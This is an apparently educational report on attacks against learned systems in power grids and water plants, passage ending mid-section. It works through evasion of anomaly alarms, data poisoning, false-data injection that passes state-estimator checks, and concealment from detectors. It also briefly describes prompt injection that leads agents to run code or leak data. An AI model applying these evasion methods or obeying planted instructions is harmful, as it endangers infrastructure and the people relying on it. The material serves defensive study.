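# Attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure: threat models and how they differ from conventional cyber intrusion

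## Learned systems in critical infrastructure and how a threat model describes an attack on them

Critical infrastructure comprises the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, health, finance and government services. The computers and devices that monitor and control its physical processes are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. Much of the software in both follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but some now consists of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data (machine learning).

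A hand-written alarm for a water tank might sound whenever the level passes four metres. For a learned alarm, engineers collect months of recorded levels, flows and pump states, and a fitting procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the records as closely as possible. An attacker who can influence the data such a system reads or learns from can sometimes get the output they want without breaking into the computer that runs it. A conventional intrusion, by contrast, is unauthorised entry into computers or networks, through stolen credentials, software flaws or exposed devices, to read, change or command them.

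### Where operators use learned systems

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels, from the sensors up to the company's business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by these levels.

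| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | The devices supply data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one machine or line | Lightweight pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
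| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) and production management systems | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models, which turn readings into a forecast or a category, dominate levels 0 to 3. One common kind is the anomaly detector, which learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Language models, which produce text in response to text, sit mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent can also call tools and take actions. An attacker needs a different kind of access for models near the process than for models in the office, because the former take in measurements and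 the latter take in documents and messages.

CISA presents these as "established and potential" applications, and there is little evidence of how many are in use. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and research literature on finance, energy and water before a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found that operators have long used predictive AI, and that the scanning of security logs for anomalies dates back to the 1990s. They found no explicit example of generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in OT. They also could not tell how many organisations use AI or for what, and many of the uses in the literature existed only in laboratories. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sorted more than 150 uses into ten categories but did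 not specify the uses. So a published attack on a type of learned detector does not establish that any utility runs that type.

The use of learned systems in infrastructure may also have changed since 2024 in a way that is hard to see from outside. CISA notes that vendors increasingly build AI into OT devices, such as models that predict a power grid's frequency, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to function. An operator could acquire a learned system by replacing a piece of equipment.

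The Purdue model describes industrial sites, and much infrastructure lies outside it. Crichton and colleagues have a separate "sector-specific" category for uses such as fraud detection in finance and forecasts of power demand. Cameras that recognise road signs and face recognition at a tax office do not fit the model either, although the same kinds of attack apply to them.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and failures without an attacker

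On April 29, 2024, DHS announced guidelines on AI risks to critical infrastructure, SC Media reported. According to SecurityWeek, the guidelines divide these risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The guidelines build on risk assessments that the agencies responsible for the 16 US infrastructure sectors had completed that January, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

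The tank alarm illustrates all of them. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing email to a plant engineer, then logs in with the password the engineer gives away. That is an attack using AI, and it would work just as well against a plant with no learned system. Duo's *DHS Releases AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* lists this sort of social engineering, or deceiving people to gain access, under the same heading. If somebody instead slightly alters the sensor readings so that the learned alarm stays silent, the AI is the target. If the alarm misses a flood because its training records covered only dry years, that is a design failure and involves no attacker.

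"Attacks on AI" has a somewhat narrower meaning here than in the DHS wording, which would also cover an intruder who deletes a model from a server. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST AI 100-2 E2025. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It leaves break-ins on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity and excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

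### A worked example: the alarm that stays silent

Take an alarm that receives three sensor readings, a, b and c, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It sounds when

2a − b + 0.5c ≥ 1.

The fitting procedure produced the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. During an emergency, the sensors read (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). The score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.3, and the alarm sounds.

Now an attacker shifts each value by 0.1, lowering a, raising b and lowering c. The alarm receives (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), which scores 1.8 − 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so it stays silent even though the emergency is unchanged. This attack is called evasion, which means changing the input to an already trained system so that it gives the output the attacker wants. The change, here 0.1 per sensor, is called the perturbation, and attackers usually keep it small so that nobody notices.

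To lower the score, the attacker decreases each input that has a positive weight and increases each input that has a negative one. Changing every input by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, which is more than the 0.3 that separated the reading from the threshold. In general, if each input can change by at most ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs. If an alarm has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, its score can change by a full point even though no single reading changes by more than 0.01.

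Linear spam filters use rules this simple, and Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of them to work from 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective method that also works on neural networks, the much more complex functions used in modern image recognition. A neural network has no fixed weight per input, but an attacker who knows its internal workings can calculate how the output responds to a slight change in each input and use those slopes in place of the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. One standard version of the attacker's task is to find the smallest perturbation δ for which f(x + δ) = t, where f is the model, x the true input and t the output the attacker wants.

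The alarm's mistake comes from fitting its weights to past records. The program added and multiplied correctly both times, as it would with the same weights chosen by hand, so a code review would find nothing to repair. A false level reading fools a hand-written alarm too, but the engineer who wrote "four metres" picked a quantity that is itself the danger, so the attacker has to falsify the reading by the full distance to a safe level. Fitting selects whatever combination of readings separated good days from bad days in the records. If b happened to be low on the bad days, b gets a negative weight, whether or not it has anything to do with the cause. The records also contain only situations that the plant really produced. A true emergency with readings of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) may never have occurred, so nothing in the data ensured that the formula would handle it properly.

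Vassilev and colleagues report a similar explanation for images, where models may rely on features that predict well but do not match what people see. They also point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on. Defences against these attacks are therefore mostly empirical, adopted because they seem to work.

### The parts of a threat model

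Whether anyone could carry out the attack on the alarm depends on who the attacker is, what they stand to gain, what they know, what they can access, and what limits they face. A threat model specifies these details, which the formula leaves out.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues groups attackers' goals according to the usual divisions of computer security. An attacker may want the system to produce a wrong output of their choosing, such as silence at a particular moment (an integrity violation). They may want to make the system useless, for instance by causing so many false alarms that the staff switch it off (an availability breakdown). Or they may want to extract information from it, which the taxonomy classes under privacy. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output.

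An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows how the learned system works inside, which here means the three weights and the threshold. A black-box attacker can only observe the system's outputs, and many real situations fall in between. How much a black-box attacker can learn depends on what those outputs contain. If the alarm displays its score, an attacker can lower a by 0.1, see the score drop by 0.2 and conclude that the weight is 2. One trial per sensor recovers the whole rule. If the alarm only sounds or stays silent, the attacker has to nudge the readings back and forth across the boundary, which takes more trials. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically evade classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many queries to an online service is easy, but each query to an alarm in a plant could mean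 altering a live sensor, and half of them might set off the alarm.

An attacker who cannot inspect the target system can prepare the attack on a surrogate model, which is a copy or stand-in that the attacker trains. The attacker works out the perturbation with full white-box knowledge of the surrogate, then tries it on the target. It often works there too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. To train the surrogate, the attacker needs suitable data or outputs from the target.

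Researchers study the white-box case mainly as a worst-case test, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment is weak evidence of what an outsider could manage. Real attackers may not use either approach. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST report summarises, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, techniques that require no optimisation.

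Access means what the attacker can use or change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish, among other things, permission to submit queries and control over a running system's inputs, some of its training data, the model's parameters, its source code, and outside documents that it will read. Which input an attacker controls can determine whether the attack works. In the example, an attacker who controls only sensor c can lower its reading to 0, but the score is still 1.2 and the alarm sounds. An attacker who controls only sensor a can prevent the alarm by lowering that reading to 0.84, which brings the score to 0.98.

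Physical constraints can limit an attack. Suppose a and b are the pressures at two ends of a short pipe, so that they rise and fall together. An attacker who has to respect this can lower a, b and c by 0.1 each, but the resulting reading (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) scores 1.15 and the alarm sounds. Because b has a negative weight, lowering it raises the score. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in network security, where attack methods from image recognition produced inputs that could not exist as real network traffic, and researchers had to build the constraints into the attack. However, an attacker who falsifies the signal on its way to the alarm can send a physically impossible pair of pressures. The constraint limits the attacker only if something in the plant compares the two pressures, or if the attacker has to act through the water itself.

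### The other main types of attack

Unlike evasion, which leaves the model unchanged, data poisoning alters the data a system learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the plant refits its alarm every month and sets the threshold 0.05 above the previous month's highest score. An attacker who keeps each month's highest score 0.01 below the current threshold raises the threshold by 0.04 a month without setting off the alarm. After eight months the threshold has risen from 1 to 1.32, so the emergency reading of 1.3 passes without any perturbation.

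Plants have reason to retrain their detectors because signals drift as equipment ages or operations change, and a detector that never adapted would overwhelm operators with false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on detectors for industrial control systems in which an attacker uses this retraining to feed in imitations of corrupted sensor signals, so that the detector later misses the real attack. Other forms of poisoning target a few chosen inputs or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain pattern appears in its input. Poisoning is hard to carry out outside the laboratory because the attacker needs influence over training. The documented cases in the NIST report, including mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept updating themselves on data from outsiders.

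Other attacks extract information. By querying a model, an attacker may be able to tell whether a given record was in its training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or learn general facts about it. CISA warns that measurements such as voltages, pressures and flow rates reveal information about an organisation's activities, and that a model trained on these otherwise short-lived readings may preserve them in statistical form. Attackers can also extract the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker can't extract an exact copy but can rebuild a model that performs similarly, often as a step towards another attack. For example, a black-box attacker may extract a model to use it as a good surrogate for evasion.

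Prompt injection is an attack on language models. In the form that Vassilev and colleagues call *indirect*, a third party plants text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker is the user who types the prompt. The attack works because the operator's instructions and the document to be summarised arrive through the same channel, and nothing in the design reliably marks which is the command and which is the content. The NIST report compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

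Text planted in a document can make a model that only writes summaries produce a misleading one, which can do harm if someone acts on it. An agent can do harm directly, because the planted text may lead it to run code or send data out. The attacker only needs a way to get the document in front of the model, and does not need the model's weights or gradients.

### Five questions for comparing cases

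Results in this field are notoriously hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers routinely rest on different assumptions and methods, and a success rate against a grid detector has no obvious exchange rate with one against a face-recognition check. The same five questions therefore go to every case, from power grids to control rooms:

1. What does the attacker gain?
2. What must the attacker know?
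3. What must the attacker be able to touch?
4. What physical or engineering limits apply?
5. What would stop the attack?

Defences inside the model deserve some scepticism because their record is poor. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team got around ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another got around 13 published defences. Adversarial training is the best known of the approaches that have held up better. Developers generate manipulated inputs during training and teach the model the correct answers for them. This takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that no small perturbation can change the output, does not yet scale to large models.

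An attacker who defeats the three-sensor alarm keeps it silent during an emergency. To do this, they must know the weights, or at least their signs and rough sizes, and be able to alter the reading from sensor a or from several sensors together. If the plant compares related readings, the altered readings must also pass that comparison. Retraining the alarm on manipulated readings might help somewhat to prevent the attack. A separate switch, triggered directly by the dangerous quantity and out of the attacker's reach, would sound the alarm regardless of the learned formula's output.

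## Power grids: false measurements and the learned detectors meant to catch them

Operators of a transmission grid infer its condition from meters, all of them slightly inaccurate and some late or broken. A program called a state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to find the voltages and phase angles that best fit them. The phase angle at a point is how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point, and the power flowing along a line is roughly proportional to the difference in angle between its ends. Control centres use the estimates to look for overloads, decide which power stations run and, in many markets, calculate prices.

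Engineers write the estimator from the laws of electricity, with nothing fitted to past records. A learned detector sits behind it and is meant to catch false readings that the estimator's own test lets through. An attacker who wants to falsify the state of the grid may therefore have to get past two alarms that work on different principles.

### False readings that agree with one another

In its simplest, linear form, the estimator assumes that

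z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H is a table of numbers describing how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. The estimator picks the state x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, which are the gaps between the readings z and the values Hx̂ that the model predicts. The solution is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. (Practical estimators give accurate meters more weight, which does not affect the argument.) If the sum is still large at the best fit, some reading must be wrong, and the program raises a bad-data alarm.

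Suppose two identical lines side by side each carry x megawatts. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the flow at the point that feeds both, so H = (1, 1, 2). The meters read 10.1, 9.9 and 20.0. The estimate of x is (10.1 + 9.9 + 2 × 20.0) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 60/6 = 10. The residuals are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.02.

An attacker who adds 4 to the third reading alone moves the estimate to 11.33, but the squared residual rises to about 5.35 and sets off the alarm. If the attacker instead adds 2, 2 and 4 to the three readings, the meters show 12.1, 11.9 and 24.0. The estimate is now 12, but the residuals are still 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so the test gives the same result as before and the operator believes that each line carries a fifth more power than it does.

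Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works in general. If the false data have the form a = Hc for any vector c, the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. Real power flow is not linear, but the trick carries over. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a review by a task force of the engineering association IEEE, give the nonlinear version. The attacker adds h(x̂ + Δ) − h(x̂), where h is the full measurement function and Δ the wanted shift. At the shifted state the residual equals the old one, and since the estimator looks for the best fit, it can only end up with the same residual or a smaller one.

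To do this, the attacker has to know H, meaning the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines, at least around the target. The attacker must also be able to change every reading that the shift affects, which in the example is all three. In a large grid, each reading depends on only a few nearby points, so a local shift requires changing only the readings of nearby meters. This usually takes physical tampering or a conventional intrusion into meters or communication links, but the attacker doesn't have to touch the control centre's computers.

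The same algebra shows that the attack fails if the attacker cannot alter the third reading, because 2c must then be 0. More generally, no undetectable shift is possible when the protected meters alone determine the whole state. This requires at least as many protected readings as there are state variables, which means many meters in a big network.

### Making money from a false picture

A saboteur could use false data to hide an overload. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe how an operator who underestimates the load on a line may schedule more power through it, which could damage equipment or, in severe conditions, set off cascading failures. But an attacker may also have reasons to avoid causing an outage.

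In many wholesale markets, the price of electricity differs from place to place. When a transmission line is full, cheap power on one side cannot reach customers on the other, where the price rises. *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets* (Xie, Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) combines these price differences with virtual bidding, in which traders buy or sell power for the next day without producing or consuming any, then reverse the trade at that day's prices.

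In an invented example, a trader buys 100 megawatt-hours at A for $30 each and sells 100 at B for $40 each, which leaves $1,000 in hand. The next day the trader has to sell at A and buy back at B. If the line between them is still full and the prices have not changed, this costs $1,000 and the trader makes no profit. But suppose false readings lower the estimated flow to just below the line's limit. The line no longer appears congested, so the market calculates a single price, say $35, for both places. Reversing the trade then costs nothing, and the trader keeps the $1,000.

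Xie, Mo and Sinopoli demonstrated the scheme on a simulated grid with 14 buses (a bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect). The false data only has to move one estimated flow across one limit, and the trader can repeat the attack until someone notices. The scheme can also work in reverse. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that understating a line's capacity makes the line appear congested, which brings more expensive power stations into use and raises prices.

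As far as the public record goes, this threat is still theoretical. The real incidents that Zografopoulos and colleagues list, beginning with the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, include no case of false data crafted to pass a state estimator.

### What a learned detector adds, and how well it works

The residual test compares readings with one another at a single moment and has no record of what the grid normally does. A flow of 12 may be ordinary at six in the evening and unusual at four in the morning, and a detector trained on past readings can in principle tell the two cases apart.

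Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, tested this on simulated versions of two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses. They generated 90 days of snapshots at 15-minute intervals and, in some of the episodes, shifted up to half of the phase angles with consistent false data. The bad-data test flagged the falsified snapshots about as rarely as the honest ones, roughly 1% of the time, just as the algebra predicts. The best learned detectors separated the two almost perfectly, with a macro-F1 of 0.996 on the small grid and 0.997 on the large one. (Macro-F1 averages a detector's performance on attacks and on normal data. Perfect detection scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.)

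Those simulated loads follow fixed daily and weekly profiles with small random deviations, so normal behaviour is probably easier to learn there than in a real grid. The study's main dataset is harder for the detectors. It comes from a testbed at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory that connects physical equipment to a simulated grid, and it covers injected commands and altered relay settings as well as false data. Neighbouring rows in its files are nearly identical. When Islam and Shihavuddin split the rows at random into training and test data, their best model scored 0.905, because almost half of the test rows were in effect already in the training data. The same model scored 0.594 when they held out whole files.

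Five earlier studies of this dataset report scores of 0.89 to 0.94, but all five drew training and test rows from the same files. A detector with a true score of 0.594 is weak enough that an attacker has little need for evasion techniques.

It is also unclear how many control centres run such detectors. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that control centres increasingly adopt them, but cites only research papers on detector designs for this.

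### Why tricks from image recognition fail

Early studies of how an attacker could get past a good detector borrowed evasion methods from image recognition, where they work very well. Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which slightly stronger perturbations to an image quickly raise the success rate while barely changing the picture. Against a grid detector, the success rate stays low as the perturbation grows, and the residual rises until it triggers the bad-data alarm.

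The three meters show why. The attacker has already falsified their readings to 12.1, 11.9 and 24.0, which gives a squared residual of 0.02. Suppose the learned detector would stop flagging the attack if the first and third readings were 0.5 lower and the second 0.5 higher. The readings would then be 11.6, 12.4 and 23.5, and the squared residual would rise twentyfold to 0.40. The attacker would evade the learned detector but trigger the older residual test. An image classifier usually has no second test of this kind, because no physical equation determines a pixel's value from its neighbours.

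The attacker can keep the residual unchanged only by adding multiples of (1, 1, 2), which in this tiny grid makes the original falsification larger or smaller. A shift of 1.5 instead of 2 might get past the learned detector, but it reduces the effect by a quarter. If the trader needed the full shift to bring the estimated flow below the limit, the attack fails.

Larger grids give an attacker more ways to evade a detector. In Islam and Shihavuddin's simulations, 82 readings depend on 27 state variables in the small grid, and 726 readings depend on 235 in the large one. The attacker can look for a combination of shifts in the readings that avoids triggering the detector and barely changes the one power flow that matters to the attack. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, researchers have done this by adapting the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method first used on images. They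 start from false data that already pass the residual test and search for further changes that also pass it. They then measure the "change of attack intensity", which is close to 1 if the original attack's effect survives. Existing studies generally find that attacks with higher success rates score lower on this measure.

### How far physics protects a detector

Islam and Shihavuddin ran both kinds of attack against the same simulated grids. The bad-data test flagged every row they had perturbed without regard to power flow, including rows with only random noise added, but it flagged rows altered by a consistent shift no more often than untouched ones.

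In the consistent attacks, the attacker had full white-box knowledge of the detector and the measurement model, and could shift each state variable by up to a tenth of its usual standard deviation. A neural network that had scored at least 0.988 fell to 0.30 on both grids, below the 0.33 that a detector would score by giving the same answer every time. A quantum-kernel classifier, which compares data points through a simulated quantum circuit, fell to 0.26 and 0.25 on the two grids. Some of this drop requires no skill, since random consistent shifts of the same size already lowered both detectors' scores to between 0.37 and 0.59.

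So the laws of physics do not protect an accurate detector from an attacker who has full knowledge of it. The results do not show how many attacks would evade detection and still have their intended effect. The researchers perturbed both normal and falsified snapshots, so a low score can come from false alarms as much as from missed attacks.

Physical constraints limit outsiders much more, since they have to work through a surrogate model. With the same small shifts, physically consistent attacks prepared on neural networks and similar surrogates did only a fifth to a third as much damage to decision-tree detectors as unconstrained attacks did. On the larger grid, however, attacks prepared on one tree-based model still worked on others, so an outsider who correctly guesses the type of detector is in a better position.

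The testbed data support the same conclusion, though the detectors there were weak to begin with. Islam and Shihavuddin applied a consistency check to measurements from protective relays, which disconnect a line when they sense a fault. The check flagged every row of the attacks that ignored physics. When they altered one relay's basic measurements and recalculated everything derived from them, the check flagged at most 0.8% of the rows, and the attack still made two detectors perform worse than guessing.

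The results also suggest some caution about claims that a detector is robust. On the testbed data, the quantum-kernel classifier looked hard to fool because an attack transferred from a surrogate model lowered its score only from 0.56 to 0.52, but an attack designed for that classifier lowered the score to 0.01.

What the operator would notice depends on the detectors' alarm thresholds, which the attacker does not set. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, one transferred attack made three of the testbed detectors flag 92–94% of normal rows, while a fourth raised almost no alarms and caught 1% of attacks. When the thresholds allowed 5%, the fourth flooded the operator with alarms too. An attacker who cannot see the threshold may not know whether an attack will produce many alarms or almost none.

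### An attack built from local data and old alarms

White-box knowledge of a control centre's detector is a strong assumption, and Ren and colleagues tried to design an attack that requires less knowledge. Their attacker cuts or alters transmission lines in one part of the grid, blocks the measurements from that area, and falsifies a few readings from the buses around it. The control centre's learned detector uses the remaining data to identify which lines are down. The attacker wants it to miss the damaged lines and report intact ones as down.

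This attacker knows the local network and can read local measurements. From eavesdropping, they also have a record of the detector's past outputs, but they cannot query it and do not know how it works. The attack then runs in stages:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate, made of several neural networks, to reproduce the detector's past outputs from local measurements.
2. A second model learns the remaining differences between the two and corrects for them. This is necessary because the attacker and the control centre see different parts of the grid.
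3. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error against the surrogate, picks the readings to falsify. In the main test it may pick up to nine.
4. An optimiser sets the size of each change, which can be at most a quarter of the reading's value (with a tiny fixed allowance for readings near zero).

Ren and colleagues tested the method only on simulated grids, one with 30 buses and one with 118, using 1,000 attack cases on each. The detector combined three neural networks.

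| | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that the detector had to judge | 8 | 24 |
| Average F1 before the false data | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Average F1 after the false data | 0.517 | 0.627 |
| Intact lines wrongly reported, before and after | 5%, 50% | 30%, 42% |
| Fully located attacks in which the false data hid at least one line | 191 of 258 (74%) | 189 of 408 (46%) |
| The same, with random false data | 63 of 258 (24%) | 103 of 408 (25%) |

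(F1 here balances the damaged lines that the detector missed against the intact ones that it wrongly reported.)

The success rates of 74% and 46% cover only the cases in which the detector located all the damaged lines before any false data was added. There were 258 such cases out of 1,000 on the small grid and 408 on the large one. Random changes to the readings also did a fair amount of harm. On both grids, the method still beat two attacks that were allowed to query the detector, though the querying attacks did better on the small grid when twelve or fifteen readings could be changed.

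A bigger gap is that the optimisation limits the number and size of the attacker's changes but doesn't require the false readings to agree with power flow. Since Islam and Shihavuddin's bad-data test caught every inconsistent row, the attack might do much worse against a control centre that runs such a test alongside the detector. This is uncertain because the two studies use different grids and the blocked measurements leave the test with less to compare. Ren and colleagues themselves list power-flow checks among the possible countermeasures.

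This attacker also cannot really hide the attack, because the operator can see that an entire area has stopped reporting. The false data confuse the operator about which lines are down, which may slow repairs or lead to a wrong decision about where to send power.

### When the detector explains itself

An attacker can learn about a detector by eavesdropping on its past outputs or by reading the explanations its owner produces. Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. For the three-sensor alarm with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a good explanation would come close to revealing the weights.

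*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado's 2026 doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines what attackers can do with this. He argues that the EU's AI Act, which emphasises transparency for high-risk systems, will lead operators to use explanation tools more, and that outside auditors and system integrators may then see the output. His targets are mostly intrusion detectors, which watch the network traffic of electrical substations, and models that recognise disturbances in power quality. He does not attack detectors of false data in state estimation, so the results apply to them only by analogy. Much of the work was done in a laboratory testbed, the KASTEL Security Lab Energy, and some of it used open-source models and data.

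One experiment used explanations of an intrusion detector's decisions to find which features of industrial network traffic mattered most to it. Small changes to those features evaded the detector and worked substantially better than changes made without the explanations. Explanations also made data poisoning more efficient, because the attacker could concentrate on influential features, and they made it easier to copy a detector by querying it.

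In one of the poisoning scenarios, an attacker broadcasts false satellite time signals by radio. Substations rely on accurate time to align their measurements, so the false signals can misalign the data. A detector trained on that data learns a distorted picture of normal operation, and the attacker never has to log in to any system.

How much explanations help an attacker must depend on what the attacker already has. Someone with full white-box access can calculate the same information directly. Explanations help most when the attacker, like the one Ren and colleagues describe, sees some outputs and has to guess the rest.

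### What would stop these attacks

Zografopoulos and colleagues note that adversarial training, the obvious remedy, and similar defences leave the detector fixed once it is in service, and that an attacker has plenty of time to study the detector because grid monitoring runs for years. In Islam and Shihavuddin's tests on the testbed data, no defence made a model robust. The strongest form of adversarial training raised one model's score under attack, but in most runs it left that model hardly better than always giving the same answer when there was no attack.

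Zografopoulos and colleagues are more hopeful about moving-target defence, in which the operator keeps changing the system so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Some grids have devices that can adjust the electrical properties of a line. Suppose the operator uses one to make the first of the two parallel lines carry only half as much as the second, a change exaggerated for illustration. H is now (0.5, 1, 1.5), and with 10 megawatts in the second line and the same meter errors as before, the meters read 5.1, 9.9 and 15.0. An attacker who still uses the old H adds 2, 2 and 4. The squared residual rises from 0.02 to about 1.13, and the ordinary bad-data test detects an attack it would have missed before the change.

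This only works if the attacker cannot learn the new values quickly and the changes are large enough to show up above the measurement noise. The changes also cost money because they move power away from its cheapest path. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a design that can use smaller changes because it combines them with a pool of different detectors that vote. An attack prepared for one detector often fails on another. Attacks transferred well between tree-based models in Islam and Shihavuddin's experiments, so the pool should probably contain different types of models rather than several versions of the same one.

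Sánchez Collado tested a lightweight moving-target defence that spreads an intrusion detector's decision over more features, so that no single feature is worth attacking. He reports that it made the detector significantly more robust with little overhead, but he does not present it as a universal fix.

Other measures limit the attacker's access. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the detector's confidence scores or reporting them less precisely, which would make a surrogate harder to train. They also suggest authenticating readings from the most influential buses at the edge of an area that could go dark. Authentication lets the control centre verify that a message came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way, so the centre can reject false data before either alarm checks them. It does not help if the attacker controls the meter. Standards for secure grid communication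 exist, and some include security extensions, but Zografopoulos and colleagues report that adoption of these extensions lags behind the installation of new equipment.

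## Water treatment plants: hiding an attack from an anomaly detector

An attacker who falsifies readings in a power grid has to satisfy equations that the operator already knows. Industrial plants each run their own process, and much of the research on protecting them trains a neural network on a plant's past records to learn how its readings are related. When a pump starts, for example, the flow reading downstream should rise and the tank the pump feeds should fill. An attacker who makes the tank overflow will usually break that pattern somewhere, and an anomaly detector may flag it.

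Sensors send readings to local controllers, which switch pumps and valves by fixed rules. The controllers then pass the readings to a supervisory computer, where the detector usually runs. An attacker can falsify a reading at either step, and what the attack can do depends on which step they choose.

### How a detector learns normal operation

A common anomaly detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the originals. It learns from records of normal operation to restore the combinations of readings that occur there. It restores unfamiliar combinations badly, so the size of the error serves as the alarm signal. Other detectors predict the next readings from the last few and measure the prediction error.

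Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an autoencoder that averages the squared errors of all n sensors:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n,

where each d is the gap between a sensor's reading and its reconstruction. The alarm sounds when ε, averaged over a short window, exceeds a threshold. The detector's designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the training data fell below it.

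Suppose that four sensors have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 during an attack, and that the detector raises an alarm when the average squared error exceeds 0.05. The average is 0.84 / 4 = 0.21, so the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker changes the fourth reading so that its error falls to 0.2, the average drops to 0.07 / 4 = 0.0175 and there is no alarm. When most of the error comes from a few sensors, an attacker may only have to alter those few, although each altered reading also affects how the network reconstructs the others.

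Such a detector can be trained without examples of attacks, which would be hard to collect without risking damage to the plant. But it is only practical if its false alarm rate is tolerable. On one test plant, the tuned detector flagged 68% of the moments under attack and 1% of the normal ones. With readings every second, that 1% amounts to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

### The plants behind the data

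Most security research on water systems relies on two test plants in Singapore, SWaT and WADI, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems* (Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues, 2025). BATADAL, another common dataset, comes from a simulation. Erba and colleagues describe WADI and BATADAL, and *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes SWaT.

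| Dataset | What it records | Normal operation | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) | A scaled-down purification plant with six stages; 51 sensor and actuator values every second | 7 days | 36, over 4 days |
| WADI (Water Distribution) | A small distribution network with reservoir and consumer tanks; 82 sensors in the stages used for detection, read every second | 14 days | 15, over 2 days |
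| BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) | A simulated distribution network from a 2016–2017 competition; 43 tank levels, pressures, flows and pump or valve states, every 15 minutes in Erba and colleagues' version | 365 days | 14 |

None of the three datasets comes from a working utility, and researchers staged or simulated all the attacks. In a typical SWaT attack, the attacker falsifies a sensor reading to show a low water level, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

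### Hiding the traces of an attack

Erba and colleagues assume an attacker who has reached the plant's network and can rewrite some of the messages between the local controllers and the supervisory computer. The attacker disturbs the physical process separately, for example by switching pumps. Because the false readings go only to the detector, the attacker can choose whatever values look most normal.

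The simplest method is replay, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The attacker records readings on a day of normal operation and plays them back at the same hour during the attack.

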